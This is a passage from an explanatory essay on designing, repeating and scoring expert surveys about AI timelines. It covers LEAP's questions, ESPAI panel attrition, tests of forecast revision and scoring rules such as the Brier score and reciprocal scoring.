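Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from the answers to one wording. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, a defender could have said that people had noticed the framing and resisted it. This logic is right. In ESPAI, for example, the HLMI answers look reasonable until one sees the answers about occupations. But it shows only that LEAP's scenarios might have shifted the answers. To find out, the institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with little or no progress. If the share for rapid progress fell, the original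 options had been shifting answers toward faster progress.

Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the institute, in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy thought this was a separate problem of measuring very small probabilities. That seems fair for a question about AGI by 2040, to which few experts would give such a tiny chance, but less so for a question about AGI by next year, to which more of them might.

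### Questions that the panel itself will settle

The dispute revealed a more definite error. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. But the institute's *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it anyway if it doesn't. On average she expects

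share choosing "rapid" = pa + (1 − p)b

Three invented panellists show how little the answer reveals about p:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Second panellist | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Third panellist | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

All three panellists would answer 23%, although one thinks rapid progress is ten times as likely as another does. The second mostly expects her colleagues to exaggerate, and the third expects them to be hard to impress.

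The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalises the squared error, each panellist should give the mean of their probability distribution for the share. If it penalises the absolute error, each should give the median. The first panellist would then answer 0% and the second 20%, though neither has changed their beliefs about AI.

Few people will work this out while taking a survey. One forecaster who took part said on the forum that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. The published average probably mixes answers to the question as written with answers to simpler questions that resemble it.

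The institute accepted the criticism after Bouchard and another forum user pressed the point, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report and the announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from the answers how probable the experts thought that scenario was.

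The institute asked in this way because no instrument can measure which scenario 2030 best matches, and without some judge it could not score the answers or reward accurate ones. Murphy defended the use of the panel's later opinion as an application of the wisdom of crowds, and cited earlier research on similar methods. Using the panel also stops a participant who would call any future "rapid" from marking his own forecast correct.

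But panelists then also have to forecast their peers' opinions, which hiding names and collecting private estimates are supposed to prevent. On the board member's panel, a researcher who expected her colleagues to be repeating the chief executive's view in 2030 would have to include that view in her answer, even if she thought it was wrong. She would also be one of the 25 judges, with 4% of the vote.

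An organiser who needs a question of this kind can first ask for each person's own probability, then separately ask what share of the panel they expect to agree. She can report the first answer now and score the second later.

A survey question is better if an outside measurement can settle it. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The institute also asked what length of task AI would be able to do at this success rate by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

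The experts' two answers don't fit together well. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, about three years before the experts' answer of the end of 2030. They may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have thought differently when giving a year than when giving a length. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, are more consistent. Asking both ways lets the organiser notice such mismatches and follow them up.

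A benchmark question also has limits. METR's tasks cover software, which is much narrower than AGI. METR also added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, so experts who answered late could have known something that early respondents didn't.

### Better answer forms

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The organiser usually asks for a range that the expert is 80% sure contains the true value. In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) instead tried the four steps that the IDEA protocol later adopted. In the last step, experts state how confident they are in their range.

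Researchers tested this in three studies with a total of 79 experts, who predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. After the researchers adjusted all the ranges to 80% confidence, they contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in most earlier studies. In the two studies that compared formats directly, the four-step format did better than the usual three-step format, although the size of the advantage was very uncertain.

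Suppose a panellist gives 2029 as the earliest realistic year for AGI, 2055 as the latest and 2035 as her best guess, and is 60% confident in the range. To get an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The six years before it become eight and the 20 years after it become about 27, so the adjusted range runs from 2027 to 2062. If she had been only 40% confident, the range would have started in 2023, which has already passed. The method was also designed for quantities that certainly have a value, and AGI may never arrive. For AI timelines, it makes more sense to keep the order of the questions, asking for the earliest and latest dates before the best guess, than to rely on the arithmetic.

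The starting position of an on-screen slider can anchor people's answers. Liu and Conrad (2019), in *Where should I start?*, ran four web experiments with more than 5,000 people. On scales from 0 to 100, more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that value. Shorter scales showed no consistent effect. When the slider had no starting position and appeared only after a click, more people skipped the 100-point questions. Having people type a number into an empty box also avoids a starting position, but the organiser should still check for skipped answers.

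The form also needs an option for people who think the event will never happen. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". They asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is an easier target than ESPAI's, although both surveys use the term HLMI. The median year was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

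For the 90% year, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median from 2075 to roughly the 60th percentile of the years given. The long list of years also made the mean almost useless, because it let a few respondents choose extremely late dates. These raised the mean to 2183, more than a century after the 2075 median.

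Survey forms now also need an option for "already". In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 3.9% said nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. If the form had asked only for a future year, those 22.3% would have had to skip the question or make up a stricter definition.

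The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. About 37% said yes when this question came first, and about 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because people wanted to be consistent. An organiser can randomise the order of questions about separate topics, such as coding, robots and AGI. This stops every answer from shifting the same way, though it doesn't remove the effect of order, and in a large survey it lets the organiser measure the shift.

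Splitting the panel between two wordings works the same way and needs as many people. ESPAI could measure a 17-year difference because it had hundreds of answers to each version, but the board member's panel of 25 is too small for this. It is better to give everyone on such a panel both forms, with a random half getting the fixed-years questions first.

### Rewriting a question about AGI

Suppose the board member's organiser has drafted this question: "Our chief executive expects AGI by 2028. When do you think we will get there: 2027, 2028, 2029 or later?"

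The survey question opens with a leader's predicted date for AGI, and three of its four answer options are within a year of that date. Ines, whose median year is 2035, has to choose "later", as does someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The organiser doesn't define AGI, so one researcher may be predicting when there will be a good coding assistant and another when a machine will run companies. The word "we" in the question could mean the company or humanity. The question also doesn't ask for a probability.

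A better version would define the event first:

> The event happens when at least one AI system anywhere, released or not, can do 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. A job counts if the system could do a year of its work without human help, at least as well as a typical experienced worker and for no more than that worker's pay. The system does not have to be in use. Assume that no war, disaster or government halts AI research for more than a year.

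The organiser would then ask for answers in two ways, each with empty boxes:

1. What is the probability that the event will have happened by the end of 2028? By the end of 2046? By the end of 2036?
2. By the end of which year will the probability reach 10%? 90%? 50%? (Or tick "it has already happened" or "it will never get this high".)

The organiser should name outside judges in advance and tell the panel that these judges will test AI systems on a random sample of the jobs. The assumption that no government halts research means that all panellists are forecasting the date of the same event, but the organiser can't score the forecasts if a government does halt research. She could ask separately for the probability of a halt.

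If Ines gives a 35% chance by 2036 on the first form and a median year of 2035 on the second, her answers conflict, because a median of 2035 means a 50% chance by that year. The organiser can point this out privately and ask which answer she wants to change, before she sees anyone else's forecast. The organiser should keep the original answers and word the check the same way for everyone, including people whose dates the organiser likes.

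The organiser should also test the question on a few people outside the panel, and ask each to explain the event in their own words. Anthropic learned that some staff had a different threshold in mind only after they had answered its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. If one tester describes a system that replaces workers and another describes one that could replace them, the organiser can fix the definition before she collects a wave of unusable answers.

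## Following the same experts over months and years

Once the organiser has a question that everyone understands the same way, she can repeat it every year. Suppose the panel's median year for AGI is 2035 in one wave and 2034 in the next. A median can move because different people answered or because a year has gone by, so the board member can't conclude from this change alone that the experts have seen something that makes AGI look closer.

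### When different people answer

Suppose seven people answer the first wave of a survey. The next year, the two who gave the latest dates are too busy to reply, and the other five each give a date one year later than before.

| | Median years given | Panel median |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 | 2035 |
| Second wave | 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2041 | 2034 |

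The panel's median has moved a year earlier, even though all five experts who stayed now expect AGI later. If the organiser has kept people's codes, she can compare these five with their own earlier answers and see that their median moved from 2033 to 2034.

ESPAI's published dates can't be read this way, because AI Impacts draws a fresh sample each time.

### When time passes and nothing happens

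Forecasters may leave their date alone if they have learned nothing new. In most cases they should move it later.

Ines gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2070. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else. The 10% she put on the years up to 2028 is now gone, and she has to spread her belief over what remains. If F(t) was her old probability of AGI by year t, and s is the year that has just ended, her new probability is

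new F(t) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

Her new median is the year in which her old probability reached 55%, which is 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. If her old probability rose steadily between 2035 and 2070, that year is 2040. Her median has moved five years later, although she has not changed her mind about how AI works.

Ines's original forecast already allowed for this. She gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, which would raise her 50% for 2035 to 100%. If it hadn't arrived by then, her 50% would fall to about 44%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 50%. But the organiser only runs the later wave if AGI hasn't arrived, so without other news, the forecast dates should drift later.

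How far a date should move depends on the forecast. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year has a median arrival date 14 years away, and next year it will still be 14 years away. A forecaster could likewise say every year that AI is 20 years away without contradicting herself. Someone who puts nearly all her probability on 2034 to 2036, on the other hand, should hardly change her date in 2028.

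Experts' views can therefore change even when their forecast date doesn't. ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and almost the same in the 2022 survey. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI would have pushed the date back to 2067 over that time, so researchers had probably become more optimistic about the pace of progress, provided the two samples were comparable.

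### Tests of sound revision

Economists have tests based on the principle FutureSearch cited, that a forecaster who expects to revise a forecast should revise it now. The tests work only with a probability for a fixed date, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, or a forecast of a fixed quantity. They would give misleading results for median years, which drift later even when the forecaster updates correctly.

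In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), Nordhaus checked whether one change in a forecast helps to predict the next. Let p(t) be a forecaster's probability in wave t, and r(t) = p(t) − p(t−1) the change since the previous wave. The test fits the line

r(t) = a + b × r(t−1) + e(t)

where a is a constant, b is the share of one change that tends to recur in the next, and e(t) is the part the line can't explain. For a sound forecaster, a and b are both zero. A positive b suggests that she takes in news too slowly, and a negative b that she overshoots and then turns back.

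Suppose Ines's probability of AGI by the end of 2036 goes from 30% to 38%, then 42%, then 44%. Each change is half the previous one, so b is 0.5. If the pattern continues, her forecast will approach 46%, and a colleague who knew her habits could have told her to move straight from 30% to 46%. Nordhaus found similarly slow revisions in professional forecasts and suggested that people break news to themselves gradually.

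Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared changes with later errors:

x − F(t) = c + β × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + e(t)

Here x is the outcome, F(t) is the panel's average forecast of it in wave t, c is a constant, β is the slope, and e(t) is again the unexplained part. If the panel takes in only a share g of the news each time, leaving 1 − g for later, β equals (1 − g)/g. The arithmetic is the same as in Engstrom's test of the Fed's dots, with the panel's last forecast in place of the old dot. For US inflation forecasts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at about 1.2, so the average forecast took in a little under half of the news each quarter.

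An AI panel might update its forecasts just as slowly. Suppose it does, and it raises its average forecast of the longest software task AI will manage by the end of next year from 4 hours to 6. The board member should then expect about 6 + 1.2 × 2 = 8.4 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Either slow updating or a single bad assumption would produce such errors. The regression can be used to distinguish the two causes, because slow updating makes the errors larger after larger revisions.

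The average forecast can respond too slowly to news even when individual panellists don't. If every panellist sees a different piece of evidence and sensibly gives it limited weight, the average will move less than all the evidence together would justify. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that individual economic forecasters often overreacted to news even where the average underreacted. If panellists keep the same code across surveys, the organiser can test both the individual forecasts and the average.

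Both regressions look at the direction of changes. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, looked at their size. They measured a forecaster's movement M over waves 0 to T by adding up the squared changes, and her fall in uncertainty R by comparing the start with the end:

M = [p(1) − p(0)]² + [p(2) − p(1)]² + … + [p(T) − p(T−1)]²

R = p(0) × [1 − p(0)] − p(T) × [1 − p(T)]

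p × (1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, M and R are equal on average, though not on every question.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 20% probability, and one in five occurs. When she learns the outcomes, her probability rises by 0.8 for each event that occurred, so M is 0.64, and falls by 0.2 for each of the others, so M is 0.04. The average movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Her uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero, so R is also 0.16.

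If she had gone up to 40% on a rumour each time, and back to 20% when it faded, each rise and fall would have added 0.08 to her movement. Her average movement would then be 0.24, more than the 0.16 fall in her uncertainty, which is a sign of overreaction. A forecaster who updates too slowly has less movement than her fall in uncertainty. If she goes from 50% to the right answer in five steps of 10 points, her movement is only 0.05, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25.

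This test is useful for AI timelines because the organiser can compute M and R between any two waves without knowing the outcome, even if the event is decades away.

However, all these tests rely on averages over many separate questions, and the arrival of AGI is one question. Three surprising models in a row could lead sound forecasters to raise their probabilities three times. Having 25 panellists does not provide 25 separate tests if they all read about the same models. The organiser would do better to repeat dozens of narrower questions, on topics such as robots, drug trials and electricity, and check whether the panel revises its answers too slowly.

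### Showing people their previous answer

Ines may not remember what she wrote a year ago. If she said 35% then and says 40% now, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had the same vague belief both times and picked a different number.

Such noise distorts the tests. Suppose an expert's real belief never changes, but each answer is off by about 5 points at random. An answer that is too high will usually follow a rise and come before a fall, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5, and she appears to overreact. In a panel that also takes in news too slowly, the noise could cancel the effect of the slowness and make the revisions look sound.

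Showing Ines her old answer would remove most of these accidental changes, but it would also anchor her, all the more because the answer is her own. She might keep it to avoid looking inconsistent, or because that is less work than thinking again. MIT's organisers had this problem when they pre-filled answers in their Delphi survey on AI risk.

Studies on other subjects suggest that people accept a false record of their earlier answers fairly easily. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people rate moral statements on paper, secretly reversed the meaning of two of them, and asked people to explain their ratings. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Eggs and Jäckle (2015) studied a German household survey in which a data error had led interviewers to remind people of the wrong benefit history, which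 many confirmed.

Neither study involved forecasts, and a researcher who has defended 2035 for years would probably notice if a form showed 2045 instead. But the results are a good reason not to fill in the answer box with the expert's previous forecast.

The organiser can instead collect a new estimate first, then show the old one beside it and ask whether the difference is intended. Ines can correct her new answer if she had just forgotten the old one, or explain that a new model changed her mind, which tells the organiser why her forecast moved. The organiser should keep the estimate from before the reminder, because only that one is not anchored to the old answer. The organiser could also show a random half of the panel their old answers before they give new ones, and compare how many people in each half leave their forecast unchanged.

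### How LEAP works

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, follows named individuals through roughly monthly waves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. It began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Its membership over the first three waves was as follows:

| | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
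|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | about $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | about $83 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Twelve of the experts have appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

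Invitees could also recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which helps keep a panel from filling up with people who think alike. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them, and most of the participants from the general public had taken part in the institute's earlier research.

The people who accepted differed from the group the institute had set out to recruit. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups and found that the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between the company researchers who agreed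 to take part and those who declined.

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, with background figures and a box for reasons. Besides the flat payment, panellists can win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Several panellists skip questions they have inside information about, so the people who know most are sometimes missing from the answers.

Unlike a Delphi survey, LEAP has no rounds. Panellists give one forecast per question, without teams or discussion. Murphy and colleagues left out discussion because debate had generally failed to settle disagreements in the institute's XPT. Panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's only after the institute reports the results. Their first answer to a question is therefore a private estimate, but if the question is repeated, they may remember the panel's earlier answers.

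Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that giving everyone the same background figures makes the forecasts less independent. If the figure for the current share of work done with AI is too low, everyone starts from the same underestimate.

### LEAP's first repeated question

In summer 2025 the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They divided their probability among levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7, labelled "technology of the decade", includes credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below.

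The institute asked again in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, about nine months later. It calculated each person's expected level by multiplying every level by its probability and adding up the results. Among people who answered both times, the averages were:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
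| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Since 264 experts and superforecasters answered both waves, changes in membership can't explain the rise in the first two rows. The passage of time can't easily explain it either, because 2040 was nine months closer in the second wave, which should have slightly lowered the expected effect if little had happened in between.

A good deal of individual movement doesn't show in the averages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If these are shares of the 264, about 40 people moved up by more than a point and about 29 moved down by more than a point. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a general rise comes more from the averages and from the share of experts who thought "technology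 of the century" was the most likely level, which grew from 38% to 53%.

The gap between experts and superforecasters also shrank, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters may have moved toward the experts after seeing the published results. But the experts' forecasts also rose, and copying the superforecasters would have lowered them, so news about AI probably accounts for at least part of the change. The institute could learn more by comparing panellists who had read the first results with those who hadn't.

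### LEAP's forecast for AGI

In the spring 2026 wave, panellists also answered a two-part question on AGI. They first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they gave the year in which they expected it.

The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

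The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

Quoting the experts' forecast as "AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These results are approximate because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and those medians may come from different people.

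Answering the question also requires predicting when the panel will agree, which could be years after such a system goes on sale. Members may keep finding occupations in which it falls short, and the panel's membership may change in the meantime.

These forecasts are a first measurement, so they can't yet show a trend. They also predate the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November 2026. Repeating the survey in spring 2027 would show whether LEAP's members have changed their forecasts too.

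The Forecasting Research Institute ran its ninth wave, on major risks from AI, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

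A near miss like this is a good reason to repeat the question. A panellist who considered only that the event hasn't happened yet would move her date later, but the directive is evidence that governments are willing to act.

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, covered the benefits of AI. For most questions the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. If the institute repeatedly asked the same experts for these forecasts and for the probability of rapid progress, it could distinguish between two changes of mind. An expert who came to expect faster AI would raise the probability of rapid progress but keep the same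 life expectancy forecast for that scenario, while one who came to think that AI will do less for medicine would lower that forecast.

### Researchers asked in 2016 and again in 2019

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which came before LEAP, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back to the 352 researchers who had answered the first ESPAI survey in 2016. They asked the same question about HLMI and got 84 replies, 49 of which they could match to usable earlier answers. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

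A little over three years had passed, so a forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance would have given a date about three years later. The other eleven years of the shift could mean that these researchers had become more pessimistic, or they could be due to chance. The change was not statistically significant, since the sample was 49 people whose dates varied widely.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the two forms of the question separately. Answers in the fixed-years group had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the fixed-probabilities group showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86). The low p-value is weak evidence that opinions about AI had really shifted, because it came from one of several tests and a real shift would probably have appeared in both groups.

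In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked a fresh sample of researchers. Under the same analysis, the 50% year was 2058 for the fresh sample in 2016 and 2060 for the one in 2019. The 2019 question used an easier target, machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. That should have produced an earlier date, so researchers may have become more pessimistic here too.

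The fresh sample did expect several nearer milestones much sooner. The 50% year for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. But researchers who gave early dates for such milestones did not tend to give early dates for human-level AI. An organiser who saw only the milestone forecasts might have wrongly concluded that timelines for human-level AI had shortened too.

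### Adjusting for dropout

The 49 people whose answers Zhang could compared across years gave a median of 2062 in 2016, slightly later than the full group's 2058. One possible reason is that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tended to give earlier dates, made up 29% of the people who did not reply in 2019 and 14% of those who did. But when Zhang and colleagues considered all the background characteristics together, none clearly predicted who replied.

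LEAP has kept more of its members. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by only 4% between the second and third. Murphy and colleagues still see dropout as a risk to measuring change and plan to monitor it.

Comparing only the people who answered both times removes the false trend in the seven-person example, but it doesn't show how those who left would have revised their answers. To estimate this, the organiser can weight the remaining participants so that they resemble the original panel.

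Suppose that in the first wave 10 of the board member's 25 researchers gave a date before 2035, and 15 gave 2035 or later. In the second wave, 9 of the 10 in the early group answer, and their dates are one year earlier on average. Only 6 of the 15 in the late group answer, and their dates are three years later on average. Across all 15 people who answered both waves, the average date moves 0.6 years later. If the organiser weights each remaining forecaster in the early group by 10/9 and each in the late group by 15/6, the average date moves 1.4 years later.

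The weights are right only if the nine missing late forecasters would have changed their forecasts in the same way as the six who replied. They are wrong if people left because their views had changed. For example, a sceptic who has come to think that AGI is near may have taken a job at an AI company that doesn't allow her to answer surveys.

The organiser can also calculate the most that the missing people could change the median. If 20 of the 25 reply, the full panel's median must lie between the 8th and 13th of their answers, sorted by date, whatever the other five believe. Dropout hardly matters if those two answers are 2033 and 2036, but if they are 2031 and 2045, the board member shouldn't read anything into a shift of two or three years.

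A single follow-up question would narrow that range. An expert who no longer has 40 minutes for a survey may still be willing to send just the year she forecasts, and the organiser should ask for it before showing her any results.

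## Rewarding honest answers and combining them

Paying panellists, as LEAP's organisers do, helps keep them answering. An organiser can also tie part of the payment to accuracy, which gives panellists a reason to think hard. But a badly designed reward can lead a panellist like Ines to write down a number she doesn't believe, even when nobody will connect it with her.

### The Brier score

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will pass a certain coding test by the end of next year. When the year is over, the organiser can grade her with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between her probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

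Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if AI passes the test and 0.09 if it doesn't.

If Ines believes 30% but writes p, she expects a score of

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

The last term is zero when she writes 30% and positive for any other answer. Her expected score is 0.21 if she is honest, 0.25 if she writes 10% or 50%, and 0.30 if she writes 0%. The same algebra works for any belief, so a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her real belief, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

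The squaring matters because if the organiser used the plain difference between forecast and outcome, Ines would expect a score of 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and would do best by writing 0%.

The reward for honesty is small, however. If the organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), Ines earns $79 on average by writing her honest 30% and $78 by writing 40%. Anyone who would give up a dollar to stay closer to the chief executive's view will change their answer, so payment can't replace anonymity. A cautious panellist might also write 50%, which guarantees $75, whereas an honest 30% earns either $51 or $91.

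### Prizes for first place

A single large prize attracts attention and is easy to pay, but it ruins the incentive to answer honestly. Suppose the organiser gives the prize to the panellist with the best score on this one question, and Ines expects the other 24 forecasts to be scattered evenly between 10% and 50%. The lowest forecast wins if AI fails the test, and the highest wins if it passes. If Ines gives her honest forecast of 30%, she wins only if the others all forecast higher and AI fails, or all forecast lower and AI passes. The chance of that is about one in 17 million. If she writes 9%, she wins whenever AI fails, which she thinks is 70% likely.

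Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that the problem can arise without a formal prize. In their model, a proper scoring rule determines the forecasters' pay, but the forecasters also care about beating each other. They typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, so a reader who takes their numbers at face value will think they are overconfident. Publishing a ranking may therefore spoil an otherwise sound payment scheme. The organiser can instead tell each panellist their score but not their rank.

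*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a scheme for an organiser who has a fixed budget and wants better forecasters to earn more. Each person receives the difference between her own score and the average score of everyone else. If Ines scores 0.09 and the others average 0.16, she gains $7 on the $100 scale. The gains and losses add up to zero, so the organiser knows the total cost in advance. Ines can't change the other people's scores, so she still maximises her expected payment by answering honestly.

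### When the answer is decades away

The organiser can't calculate a Brier score for a forecast of AGI by 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 comes. A bonus based on that score could be 24 years away, so few researchers will work harder on their forecasts today to earn it.

AGI might also change what the bonus is worth. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, offered a $10,000 bet to people who expected superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. One commenter replied that many of these people also expect it to be a catastrophe, and would not be alive to collect their winnings if they were right.

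A milder version of this worry distorts answers even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose Ines believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and thinks money will be worth half as much to her if AGI arrives by then. She gives half weight to her payment in that case, so her best answer is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%. Someone who expected money to be worthless after AGI would do best by writing 0%, however likely they thought AGI was.

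The organiser can pay for accuracy on questions that resolve soon and hope that respondents will also answer long-range questions honestly. Alternatively, she can grade long-range answers against something observable today, such as other people's answers.

### Reciprocal scoring

Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who designed the method, reasoned in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and honest, her best guess of its answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

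The teams could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them gains by giving a different answer. But if everybody knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win the prize.

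To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 and analysed 1,284 participants' answers to ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID cases in India. They told one group that they would score its forecasts with the Brier score, and another that they would compare its forecasts with those of a superforecaster panel. They did not score the third group.

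The median participant's error was 0.19 standard deviations lower in the Brier group than in the unscored group, and 0.18 lower in the reciprocal group. The difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance. When Karger and colleagues graded the whole range each person had given, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, and both did better than the unscored group.

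These results show that people can forecast well when their pay depends on other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The comparison is flawed, though, because only the top five of over 400 participants in each scored group won a bonus, which gave the Brier group a contest incentive like the one Lichtendahl and Winkler warned about. The reciprocal group was also predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who turned out to be considerably more accurate than everyone else. No known panel has a comparable record on AGI.

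In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 COVID policies would save. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for US COVID deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000, so the teams' agreement did not guarantee accuracy.

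The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, where the choice of target matters a great deal. On human extinction from AI by 2100, a participant trying to match the experts would write 3%, and one trying to match the superforecasters would write 0.4%. Short-range accuracy doesn't settle which group to use, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two about equally accurate overall. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT relied mostly on trusting people with good records to be honest, despite these incentives.

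### Whether paying for predictions brings back herding

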